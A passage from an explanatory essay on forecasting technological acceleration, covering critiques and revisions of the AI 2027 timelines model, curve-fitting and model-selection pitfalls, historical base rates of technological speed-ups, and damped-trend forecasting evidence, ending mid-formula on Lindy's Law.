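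Titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which readings to trust. The table shows when each curve reaches the task lengths that Jurkovic and Lifland thought AI would need to replace the best coders.

| Story | Jurkovic: 1.5 months | Lifland: 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20 percent less time; early readings don't count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The forecasters' steepening curve, with Jurkovic's settings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
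| The fast growth since 2024 is a new constant rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually (the quadexp) | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| An S-curve levels off at 10-hour tasks | never | never |

The 11 readings did little to support the forecasters' curve over the others, so the 40 or 45 percent had to come from the arguments about task difficulty. The exercise doesn't show that the forecasters' curve was wrong. Titotal endorsed none of these curves and did not consider them equally likely.

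The model's equations for how AI speeds up research should also describe earlier years, so the critique also applied them to 2022. They implied that research that year had gone at only 0.6 times the model's baseline speed, compared with 1.1 times in 2025. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up one part of the work, developing better algorithms, by 3 to 30 percent.

This was partly a programming error. The model interpolated the speed-up between 1.1 in 2025 and, in Lifland's median case, 8.5 when AI replaced the best coders. The forecasters meant the gain over 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a speed-up of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code made the whole speed-up grow exponentially, which gives 3.06. In a note added in December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic said the error had moved the model's median date by about nine months.

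### The forecasters' reply and revisions

The forecasters accepted several corrections but stood by the steepening curve. One of their arguments is that task length measures how long people take, so an AI that does better than people on tasks of every length has no finite limit on the tasks it can do, and the trend must eventually go to infinity. The original forecast had mentioned this argument but declined to rely on it, because METR grades AI systems on whether they succeed, and their success rate could keep falling as tasks get longer. By the end of the year, the original model's successor, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), gave the argument as a reason for preferring a superexponential curve.

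Even if the argument is right, forecasters can't use it to predict when the acceleration will come or how much shorter the next doubling will be. A series can grow exponentially for years and start growing faster than that only near the end.

Lifland also answered the objection that the curve reaches infinity at the same date even if AI starts from tasks of a few nanoseconds. He wrote that anyone who lowers the starting length that far should also lower the probability that growth is already superexponential. This is a reasonable defence of the forecast as a statement about 2025, but it also means that the 10 percent rule applied only from one starting point, so forecasters could not easily test it against the earlier history.

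In May 2025 Lifland revised the model, following suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The new version allowed for uncertainty about the 10 percent and let the steepening begin later, with a probability that rose as tasks got longer. His median date for AI surpassing the best coders went from August 2027 to February 2029. The two changes to the steepening moved it by about six months, and a better treatment of diminishing returns to research moved it by thirteen.

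With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 replacement moved the median further, to about five years later than the original model's. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of those years to a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The other three came in roughly equal parts from new parameter estimates, slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments need.

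Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote the scenario, replaced the steepening curve in the new model with a plain exponential. This delayed his date for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. Changing the curve alone therefore affected his forecast about as much as all the other corrections combined had affected Lifland's.

A few months later both men moved their dates earlier again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months after new measurements from METR. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought necessary from three years to one. His median for full coding automation went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Revising a forecast when data arrive is good practice, but swings this large within a year suggest that any one version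 of the model should have had a much wider range than its formula produced.

### Why a good fit cannot choose between futures

The reason lies in how data affect the odds between two explanations. If A and B are two curves, then

odds after the data = odds before × (probability of the data under A / probability of the data under B).

This ratio depends only on each curve's values at the dates of the readings. If two curves have the same values at all those dates, the ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change, however well both fit. For example, data that end in 2026 can't change the odds between steady growth and growth that is steady until it speeds up in 2028.

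A small difference in fit is weak evidence for one curve over another. Suppose two three-parameter curves are fitted to the same 11 readings, and one has a sum of squared errors 1 percent smaller than the other's. If the errors are normally distributed, the readings are about 1.06 times as likely under the better-fitting curve. A forecaster who began with even odds should give that curve a probability of 51.4 percent, even if one curve goes to infinity in four years and the other never does.

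Sometimes the data do not contain a date at all. In the half-joking blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen (2026) tried to calculate when AI progress becomes infinite. The post uses five series: language models' exam scores, the amount of text a dollar buys, the gaps between major releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" AI behaviour. Each gets its own hyperbola,

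y = k/(T − t) + c,

with separate values of k and c but a shared date of infinity, T.

The best-fitting shared date was always infinitely far away. When T is very large, the stretch of hyperbola that covers the data is almost straight, and k and c can give it any slope and height. A straight line is therefore a limiting case of the formula, and it fitted these series best when they were taken together. A search for T that stopped at 2050 would return 2050, and one that stopped at 2100 would return 2100, only because those were the latest dates allowed.

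Pedersen then changed the rule to count only series that fitted best at a finite date. Only one of the five qualified, the count of papers about emergence, and it set the date as a Tuesday in 2034. Without that series, the date returned to the edge of the search range. The series on AI-written code had only two data points, which a hyperbola with two free parameters fits perfectly at any date. A reader found three wrong exam scores, and Pedersen corrected them, but the date did not change because those scores had never affected it. Pedersen concluded that people's excitement about AI was accelerating while the other measures rose in straight lines.

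The 1960 population fit passes this check because its best date was finite and had a margin of only 5.5 years. A forecaster should reject a date at the edge of the search range, but a date well inside the range can still be wrong.

### What penalties and tests can catch

A curve with more parameters almost always fits the past at least as well, so statisticians charge for each one. Two common scores are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For n readings with independent normal errors, they are

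AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k
BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n,

where RSS is the sum of squared misses, here on a logarithmic scale, and k is the number of parameters. Lower is better. An extra parameter costs 2 points under AIC and ln n points under BIC, so BIC is stricter once there are eight or more readings.

For the 24 population estimates from 1960, an exponential has two parameters to fit and the hyperbola has three. Suppose the exponential missed the typical estimate by 21 percent, three times as much as the hyperbola. This assumption is generous to the exponential, whose growth rate is constant, because the hyperbola's rises about thirtyfold over the period. The misfit term in AIC and BIC is then lower for the hyperbola by 24·ln 9, or 52.7 points. Its extra parameter adds back 2 points under AIC and 3.2 under BIC, so its total is about 50 points lower. Lower scores are better, and analysts usually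 treat a gap of 10 as decisive.

So neither criterion would have exposed the problem with the 1960 forecast, which failed because the pattern it was fitted to ended. The forecast was not overfitted, since its three parameters captured a strong pattern in 24 estimates. Both criteria penalize needless flexibility, but they rely on the process behind the data staying the same.

Penalties for extra parameters are more useful for short series. With 11 readings, a third parameter has to reduce the typical miss by more than 9 percent to improve the AIC score, and by more than 10 percent to improve the BIC score. A standard small-sample correction raises the AIC threshold to 21 percent. METR decided not to fit anything more complicated than an exponential. But the penalties can't help choose between titotal's two steepening curves, since both have three parameters and fit equally well.

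An out-of-sample test is stricter than checking how well a curve fits the whole series. The forecaster holds back the latest part of the series, fits each candidate curve to the rest, and compares the forecasts with the withheld data. Repeating this with several cut-off dates reduces the role of luck. Running a model backwards, as titotal did, is a related check that can expose errors years before the forecast date.

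A test of acceleration should score the growth rate as well as the level. In the population table, the hyperbola came closer to the true population than the exponential did until about 2001, so someone who tested the two curves on population alone would have preferred the hyperbola for forty years. But unlike the exponential, the hyperbola also predicts that the growth rate will keep rising. That prediction had clearly failed by 1990, when the hyperbola implied average growth of 2.4 percent over the previous decade and the actual figure was 1.8 percent.

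Before looking at the data, a forecaster should also choose the curve family, the measure, the starting date and the rule for choosing between curves. This is nearly impossible for a famous historical series, because everybody has already seen its shape. Forecasters can instead publish the formula with its numbers filled in and wait, without refitting it, since a curve that its supporters refit every few years never clearly fails. Von Foerster and colleagues published their formula this way, so we can still learn from their forecast after 66 years.

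Finally, readers need to know about every curve and series the forecaster tried. If noise alone gives each of five independent series a 20 percent chance of pointing to a finite date, the chance that at least one does so is 67 percent. Pedersen reported all five, so readers can see how little evidence supports the date. Readers learned less from the promotional chart for *AI 2027*. Its caption said that each doubling gets 15 percent easier, while the model used 10 percent, and Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve had not come from the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has since published a comparison of eight curves for AI progress, which at least lets readers see how the losing curves performed.

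## How often technologies have sped up

When several curves fit a series equally well, a forecaster can look at how often comparable series have sped up. No single study gives this base rate for technology. Researchers have measured different things, such as costs, performance records and sales, and most of their data come from technologies that succeeded.

### Costs over ten to forty years

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected whatever yearly cost and production figures they could find for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors. Each series covered 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from many past dates, each time using only the data up to that date, and checking the forecasts against what followed.

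Wright's law, under which each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage, gave the best forecasts. A generalized form of Moore's law, under which the cost falls by the same percentage each year, did almost as well. The two are hard to tell apart because cumulative production usually grew exponentially. A formula that combined them fitted past costs well but forecast later ones so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it.

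Forecast errors grew with the horizon, and the square root of the typical logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 a year. For electricity from household solar panels, using data up to 2009, the expected error was a factor of two in 2020 and a factor of about five in 2030.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how such errors should grow if the underlying rate of improvement never changes. In their model, the logarithm of cost moves each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If σ is the typical size of a shock and a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is roughly

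σ²·(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from the error in the estimated drift. If the drift is estimated from five yearly changes, the two terms are equal for a forecast five years ahead, but the second is four times the first for a forecast twenty years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond (2016) started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, among them nuclear power and crude oil. For the other 53 they made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as their model predicted, once they allowed for shocks that partly carry over into the following year. Forecasts also improved when they used more of the past, as one would expect if rates of improvement rarely change. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, the opposite of what a general speed-up would produce, though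 there were fewer data at those horizons.

Some of the 53 may still have sped up. Farmer and Lafond saw several clear breaks in their data, where a trend changed, but did not model them separately, so any break counts as noise. The results show that breaks were too rare or too small to ruin the forecasts, but not how often technologies sped up.

The noise also makes some decades look like acceleration when the underlying rate hasn't changed, so a forecaster who counts fast decades will include some of these. Solar modules became about 10 percent cheaper each year, with typical yearly shocks of 15 percent. Under Farmer and Lafond's model with those values, the cost would fall at least twice as fast as its long-run rate in about 6 percent of decades by chance.

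### Information technology over a century

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, found acceleration over much longer periods. They tracked storage density, bandwidth and calculation speed, along with a cost-adjusted version of each. Five of these six series go back to the nineteenth century, the age of punch cards and mechanical calculators. They kept only the readings that set a new record.

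In all six series the doubling time shrank, and Nagy and colleagues could reject a steady exponential. They could not tell whether growth had sped up gradually or in a single jump, because a hyperbola and two exponentials joined at a break both fitted well. The model with a break scored better on BIC in five of the six series, but by margins too small to choose between the two. The economist William Nordhaus had earlier placed a major break in computing speed around the Second World War.

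These findings are compatible with the steady cost trends. If a growth rate rises about once a century, most century-long series will contain a rise. A 20-year series has only an 18 percent chance of containing one, so most series that short will look steady.

However, the six measures are weak evidence about technology in general. They reflect many of the same inventions, so they are closer to one or two independent cases than to six. Information technology is also the standard example of rapid progress, and few other fields have improved as much.

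### Sudden jumps in performance

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which was expanded until 2020, the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, from bridge spans to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The group measured each jump in years of earlier progress. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 100 units in five years, it gained fifty years' progress in five, a jump of 45 years. Under the rules in AI Impacts (2019), progress that merely arrives late does not count, so a century without change followed by a century's worth of progress at once scores zero.

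In *Discontinuous progress in history*, AI Impacts found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 equal to at least a hundred years. In many cases the earlier trend was too poorly known to show a clear departure, so the group considered only 14 large jumps robust. Ten events produced all 14. The jump from nuclear weapons equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. The group expected closer checking to add or remove no more than three events.

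On average, each trend had one large robust jump per thousand years. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

The count also depends on which curve a forecaster would have extended, since one who already expected acceleration would have been much less surprised. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically. Royal Navy warships showed 17 jumps across two measures of size under the usual linear or exponential assumptions, and none under a hyperbolic one.

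A jump in level is not acceleration in the strict sense, but AI Impacts also reported marked changes of pace in four areas:

| Trend | Pace before | Pace after |
|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | doubling in 104 years | doubling in 43 years |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Airspeed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |

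For books, the growth rate rose from about 0.7 to 1.6 percent a year after the invention of the printing press. The other three rows show absolute gains, which overstate the rise in the growth rate if the record had risen a lot in the meantime.

Smaller steps are common within individual technologies. *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, 2005) studied 14 technologies in four markets. Performance usually stayed flat for long periods and then improved sharply, instead of following a single S-curve. A forecaster who measures the growth rate during a flat period will mistake the next ordinary step for acceleration. Measuring the rate over several steps is safer.

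### The spread of new products

Wagenvoort studied how widely technologies spread, rather than their cost or performance. He collected 1,362 series and kept 120, from canals to mobile phones. Each had reached at least 80 percent of its estimated ceiling, so he could compare forecasts made early in its history with what happened later.

He found that one family of curves described most of these histories well. If x is the current level and K the ceiling, the growth rate is

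r·(1 − (x/K)^β).

With β = 1, this is the logistic curve. Wagenvoort chose β = 2/3, which makes growth slow sooner. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen 22 percent from its initial value, compared with 10 percent for a logistic. After he rescaled the histories to the same ceiling, starting growth rate and timing, the curve explained 93 percent of the variance. Other S-curves fitted the individual histories almost as well, so the choice depends partly on how well each one forecast.

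The growth rate only falls on all these curves. Wagenvoort checked whether early growth was steady by testing for a trend in the yearly growth rate over the first 10 percent of each rise. He used 131 series, including 11 extra ones for energy. At the 1 percent significance level, 116 showed no trend, 14 showed slowing growth, and only one, for crop harvesters, showed acceleration, at less than 0.2 percent of the ceiling.

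With 131 tests at that level, chance alone would produce about 0.65 false accelerations, so a single case is little evidence that any technology sped up. But some of the tests used only five or six readings and could easily have missed a real acceleration. The sample also leaves out technologies that failed and those that are still spreading. Wagenvoort found similar results with a less strictly filtered set of 154 technologies, which reduces the concern about his filtering but not about the omission of failed technologies.

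Newer technologies in the sample tended to spread faster than older ones. Selection may explain some of this, since a recent technology had to spread quickly to be near its ceiling already. If the pattern is real, a field can speed up because a faster technology replaces a slower one, even if neither accelerates.

Wagenvoort then tested forecasts made early in each technology's history. He says that forecasts made when a technology had reached 5 percent of its ceiling were typically within a factor of two, but his tables show a typical error closer to 2.5-fold. For forecasts made at half the ceiling, the typical error was about 1.4-fold.

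His first forecast ranges were also poorly calibrated. Too many technologies ended up near or above the top of the range, partly because the fits underestimated their growth rates. The largest gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies averaged 23 percentage points. Widening the ranges, especially upwards, reduced that average to 13 points.

Early sales of a new product can stay low for years and then take off. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, studied 31 household products that followed this pattern. Products launched after the Second World War took off after six years on average, compared with 18 years for earlier ones. At takeoff, the post-war products had reached about 1.7 percent of their market, and their price had fallen to 63 percent of its starting level. Price was a useful predictor, since each further 1 percent cut raised the probability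 of takeoff by about 4 percent.

All of these products eventually took off, so forecasters can't use their waiting times to estimate how likely a new product is to do so. The study also seems to conflict with Wagenvoort's, which found almost no early acceleration. One possible reason is that yearly sales can jump while the total number of products in use grows more smoothly. Another is that many long-run records begin only after a product has taken off, and Wagenvoort acknowledges that his data may leave out the earliest stages.

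### DNA sequencing after 2007

The falling cost of DNA sequencing is one of the clearest cases of acceleration. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked what its sequencing centres would spend to sequence a human genome.

| Period | Cost at start and end | Average fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 35% | 20 months |
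| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 82% | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 to $525 | 22% | 33 months |

The centres had switched from Sanger sequencing, which reads relatively few DNA fragments at a time, to machines that read millions in parallel. Companies had been selling such machines since 2005, so the cause was visible more than two years before the data showed costs falling faster.

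The faster rate lasted about four years, and most of the fall came in the first half of that period. Afterwards, costs fell more slowly than they had before 2007. A forecast made in October 2007 by extending the original trend would have been too high by a factor of about 170 four years later, but by a factor of only 27 in 2022. The episode therefore looks more like a large one-time drop in costs than a lasting acceleration. A forecaster who noticed the change in 2009 and extended the new rate for a decade would also have been badly wrong.

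DNA sequencing has by far the largest yearly noise of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's sample. With 13 years of data, their model estimates an average fall of 57 percent a year, which lies between the slow and fast rates and describes neither period well. A model with constant drift can therefore average over a real acceleration in one technology and still forecast well across the whole sample.

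### From counts to a yearly probability

To turn such histories into a probability, a forecaster first has to define the event. It might be that the growth rate at least doubles and stays there for five years. The next step is to count how many times this happened, and how many years of data there were in which it could have happened. Then

yearly rate = (events + ½) / years of data
chance within h years = 1 − e^(−rate·h).

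The extra half is a standard correction for small samples. Without it, a forecaster who found no events would conclude that acceleration was impossible.

Suppose a forecaster has 40 cost series of 25 years each, or 1,000 years of data, and finds four such accelerations. Adding half an event to the count gives a yearly rate of 4.5/1,000, or 0.45 percent, and a 2.2 percent chance of an acceleration within five years. With only four events, this five-year estimate is rough, with a 95 percent range of 0.7 to 4.6 percent. If the forecaster had found no accelerations, the same method would have given a yearly rate of 0.05 percent.

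An estimate of the yearly rate of discontinuities must also count the years of technologies that had none. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* examined 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged that 12 had undergone a "big" discontinuity. Excluding printing, the other 11 took an average of 88 years to have one, counted from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. This suggests a rate of about 1 percent a year, but only for technologies that have a discontinuity at some point, as the post acknowledges.

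The 11 waits add up to 969 years. If each of the 38 technologies without a big discontinuity had been around for 150 years, they would add another 5,700 years. The yearly rate would then be 11.5/6,669, or 0.17 percent, about a sixth of the first figure.

Related series need another correction. If the six information technology measures each sped up once in about a century, treating them as independent gives a yearly rate of speed-ups of 1.1 percent, with a 95 percent range of 0.4 to 2.1 percent. If they all reflect the same history, they count as only one event in a hundred years, which raises the estimate to 1.5 percent and widens the range to 0.1 to 4.7 percent.

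The formula also assumes the rate is the same every year. This is clearly wrong for new products, because the chance of takeoff rises as the price falls. A forecaster with enough cases can calculate separate rates by product age or price.

### Choosing the reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to calculate a base rate. The choice of reference class can affect the forecast more than the arithmetic does, as the estimates below show.

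| Reference class | Event | Yearly rate | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' 38 trends, all years pooled | Jump in level | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| The same trends, averaged one by one | Large robust jump in level | 0.1% | 1% |
| The Wikipedia list, with the assumption above | "Big" discontinuity | 0.17% | 1.7% |
| Six information technology measures | Rise in growth rate | 1.1% | 10% |

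The highest rate is more than fifty times the lowest, partly because the rates count different events. A jump worth a century of progress is rarer than a modest rise in the growth rate. The rates also cover different periods. AI Impacts' pooled figure includes thousands of years when few technologies changed quickly and many of the changes went unrecorded. A forecaster looking at the next decade should give more weight to the industrial era.

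How broadly one defines a technology may also matter. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that a category such as robotics contains many technologies, so at least one is likely to show a discontinuity even if each has only a small chance. The author split the list into broad and narrow categories and found big discontinuities in 24 percent of each. With only 50 technologies, that is weak evidence against the objection. A claim about one robot's performance still needs a different base rate from a claim that something in robotics will speed up.

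Famous technologies are a particularly bad reference class, because many became famous by speeding up. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 technologies accelerate, and that half of those become famous but only 5 percent of the other 950 do. About 72 technologies are then famous, and 25 of them accelerated. Someone who knew only the famous ones would conclude that 34 percent of technologies accelerate, when the true figure is 5 percent.

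To avoid favoring cases that sped up, a forecaster can draw cases from a list compiled for another purpose and decide what counts as acceleration before looking at their histories. The cases should resemble the present one in ways that were visible beforehand, such as the measure, the stage of development and the length of the record. The forecaster can also calculate how often acceleration occurred in both a broad class and a narrower one. If the rate over ten years is 2 percent in the broad class and 10 percent in the narrow one, that is a reasonable starting range, which the forecaster can then adjust using evidence about the particular technology.

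## The default forecast when no change has been shown

Speed-ups are uncommon, but a forecaster still has to give a figure for next year and for ten years from now. With no evidence of a change, the forecaster can continue the trend, flatten it or steepen it. Flattening has generally been more accurate in large forecasting competitions, mostly for business and economic series, but flattened forecasts for solar power have been badly wrong.

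### A trend that fades

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, objected that most methods extended a trend unchanged however far ahead they forecast. Their alternative, the damped trend, starts from exponential smoothing, which estimates a series' current level and trend by giving recent readings the most weight. The name refers to the weights and has nothing to do with exponential growth. If the level is now ℓ and the trend adds b per period, the forecast for h periods ahead is

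ℓ + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)·b.

The damping parameter φ normally lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the forecast is a straight line, and at 0 it stays at the present level, ℓ. In between, each step in the forecast is φ times the one before, and the forecast levels off at ℓ + b·φ/(1 − φ), where b is the present trend per period.

A forecaster can also apply the formula to the logarithm of a series, so that it shrinks the growth rate each year instead of the yearly addition. The table uses a starting value of 100, φ = 0.9, and a trend of either 5 units a year or 5 percent a year, compounded continuously.

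| Year | Straight line | Damped line | Exponential | Damped exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 5 | 125 | 118 | 128 | 120 |
| 10 | 150 | 129 | 165 | 134 |
| 20 | 200 | 140 | 272 | 148 |
| Limit | none | 145 | none | 157 |

Damping barely changes a forecast for next year, but its effect is large twenty years ahead. If φ = 0.9, each year's growth is 90% of the previous year's, and all future growth adds up to nine years' worth at the present rate.

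Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, interpret the formula as describing a trend that, in each period, continues unchanged with probability φ and otherwise stops. The chance that it is still running after i periods is φ^i, so the expected addition in that period is φ^i·b, and these additions sum to the damped forecast. The smooth curve is therefore an average over futures in which the trend stops abruptly at different dates. The trend lasts φ/(1 − φ) more periods on average. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, points out that this is nine periods at φ = 0.9 but only one at φ = 0.5, and he thinks it foolish to extrapolate any trend at the lower value.

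### What the forecasting competitions found

In the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis started in 1982, the organisers hold back the last readings of many series and score methods on how well they predict those readings. On the 1,001 series of the first competition, Gardner and McKenzie found little difference between damped and undamped trends one or two periods ahead. Twelve periods ahead, the average error was 16.7 percent with damping and 19.9 percent without.

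Later competitions used more series. *The Optimised Theta Method* (Fioruci, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2015) recalculated the errors for the 3,003 series of the M3 competition, and *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) did so for the 100,000 series of M4. The table gives average percentage errors. The no-change forecast repeats the latest reading, adjusted for the season.

| Series | No change | Undamped trend | Damped trend |
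|---|---|---|---|
| M3, yearly | 17.9 | 19.6 | 17.2 |
| M3, quarterly | 11.1 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| M3, monthly | 17.2 | 16.0 | 14.2 |
| M4, yearly | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |
| M4, quarterly | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| M4, monthly | 14.4 | 15.4 | 13.5 |

Damped trends were more accurate than undamped trends in every row, and in four of the six rows the undamped trend was less accurate than assuming no change. The undamped errors for M4's yearly and monthly series are about 4 percent higher than those the organisers published, but damping is also more accurate on the published figures. Undamped trends were slightly more accurate only on M4's daily series.

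The scoring rule, if anything, helped the undamped trends. It divides each error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) points out that this favours forecasts that are too high over ones that are too low. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 150 counts as a 40 percent error and a forecast of 50 as a 67 percent error. Undamped trends tend to overshoot, so they would probably have scored worse under a neutral rule.

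Not every trend needs damping. When Gardner and McKenzie fitted the method to the M3 series in 2011, the fitted trend was damped in 70 to 84 percent of them, depending on how they set the starting values. The trend did not fade in 29 to 43 percent of yearly series and 5 to 21 percent of monthly ones. Their 1985 study had found the same pattern in a smaller sample. Most of its yearly series had strong trends, the method damped only about a fifth of them, and it was about as accurate as the method without damping.

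### How far this carries to technology

None of the M competitions had a category for technology. The International Institute of Forecasters sorts the M3 series into company-level data, industry, macroeconomics, finance, demography and "other", and M4 used the same categories. The yearly forecasts also looked only six years ahead, so a result about company sales over the next few years is weak evidence about the cost of batteries in 2045.

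The undamped method was also a straight line, which adds the same amount each period, so its results tell us little about a series that has doubled every two years for decades. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) notes that the standard smoothing models offer only linear or exponential trends, and that damping is the only way to get something in between. But Castle and colleagues preferred to forecast nearly all the M4 series in logarithms, and the first principle they draw from the competitions is to damp growth rates as well as trends. One of their own simple methods halves the average growth rate.

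The competitions also did little to test acceleration. If φ is above 1, each step is larger than the last and the forecast steepens. Gardner and McKenzie called this "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting and kept φ at or below 1 in their tests, so the method could never have chosen a value above 1. Gardner cites Steven Schnaars' *Megamistakes* (1989) for evidence on steepening forecasts of technology. The book reviewed thirty years of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets, and Schnaars concluded that forecasts of accelerating growth had produced the largest errors. Published forecasts probably overrepresent exciting predictions, though, so his finding may reflect which forecasts get published as much as how steepening curves perform.

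For technology, the strength of the trend relative to the noise is the better guide. Undamped exponential trends forecast the 53 falling costs in Farmer and Lafond's data fairly well. Gardner, too, admits that damping may make forecasts too low for strongly trending series. He rejects a rule that would heavily damp any trend when the forecast period is longer than the data history. When he forecasts redemptions of frequent-flyer miles, mergers and new policies often leave him with a short relevant history but strong reasons to expect growth.

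For a technology with a long, steady record, forecasters should by default project the present growth rate for the next few years and damp it somewhat after that. If the record is short or erratic, they should start damping sooner.

### Twenty years of solar forecasts

For years, the main projections in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* showed the world adding roughly the same amount of solar capacity each year, while actual installations grew exponentially.

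| Outlook | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 244 GW installed by 2030 | The world passed this in 2016 |
| 2010 | 180 GW installed by 2024 | The world reached this by January 2015 |
| 2017 | About 74 GW added a year, on average, until 2040 | The world added about 346 GW in 2023 |

The 2017 figure was almost exactly what the world had added in 2016. Constant additions imply a steep fall in the growth rate, though they may look like a neutral assumption. Adding 74 GW to the roughly 300 GW that existed at the end of 2016 is 25 percent growth, but by 2040 the same addition would be about 4 percent.

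The agency describes its projections as scenarios of where stated policies would lead, not as forecasts. That is a fair defence when one outlook misses because governments adopt new policies. It is less convincing when a long series of outlooks all miss in the same direction, because by then a forecaster could have allowed for further policy changes.

A plain exponential would have missed too, but by less. Solar capacity grew from roughly 1 GW in 2000 to 23 GW in 2009. Extending that growth rate gives about 3,000 GW for 2023, roughly twice the actual figure of about 1,400 GW. Equal yearly additions on the way to the agency's 244 GW would have given 170 GW, about an eighth of the actual figure. Damping the growth rate with φ = 0.9 would have given about 260 GW, which is hardly better than the agency's path, while φ = 0.98 would have come close. Nobody could have known the right φ in 2009,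 but the example shows how much a long forecast for a fast-growing series depends on it.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, cites the solar outlooks as a famous case of forecasters expecting an S-curve to level off too soon. It cites United Nations projections of birth rates as another. In country after country, the rate kept falling steadily, while each new projection showed the decline flattening out almost at once.

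### Why people flatten curves

People underestimate exponential growth even when the question has no bearing on policy. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series such as a pollution index that ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years. Continuing the same growth gives about 22,000 five years later. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to answer with less than a tenth of the correct figure. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience of growth helped.

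Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the same bias in American survey data. Somebody who borrows $1,000 and repays $1,200 in twelve equal monthly instalments might think the interest rate is 20 percent. It is about 35 percent, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 for only the first month. Households that underestimated such rates more also borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other differences. These survey data cannot show that the bias caused the borrowing.

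These tasks had a right answer because participants were meant to assume that growth would continue, but growth in a real series may not continue. In *Trend Damping*, Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers (2013) tested whether people flatten trends because they start from the last reading and adjust too little. That alone would make people flatten every trend, but their forecasts were too steep for shallow trends and for trends that were already slowing. The other series that participants saw also influenced their forecasts, but people who forecast only one series showed the same pattern. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people have adapted to a world in which trends usually fade.

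The competition results support this view, since moderate damping improved forecasts for most kinds of series. But expecting every trend to fade, which works well for company sales, can fail badly on unusual series such as solar panels or compound interest. People who know about this bias can calculate the growth rate, extend it, and then decide separately how much damping the record justifies. They should not correct for the bias by steepening every forecast.

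### How long a trend is likely to last

A forecaster who expects a trend to end may want to know how soon. Alexander thinks it best to understand the process behind the trend. When nobody does, he falls back on Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. In his example, a visitor shouldn't expect a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago to erupt within the hour, but one that erupted ten minutes ago is quite likely to.

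The rule follows from assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend is t years old, the fraction of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if that fraction is below t/(t + s), so

chance of lasting s more years = t/(t + s).

When s equals t, the probability is one half, so the median remaining life equals the trend's age. Alexander applies this to AI progress, which he dates from 2019, making the trend seven years old. It therefore has a 7/9, or 78 percent, chance of lasting two more years and a 22 percent chance of ending sooner.

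This figure depends on when the trend began, which is partly a judgement about which earlier changes count as the start of a new trend. If the faster progress in METR's data since 2024 is a separate trend, it is two years old and has a 50 percent chance of ending within the next two years. Alexander also considers dating the trend from 2017, which lowers the chance to 18 percent.

It also depends on the distribution of lifetimes. Alexander says that he is assuming a Pareto distribution and wonders what that even means for AI. In general, a Pareto distribution gives

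chance of lasting s more years = (t/(t + s))^a,

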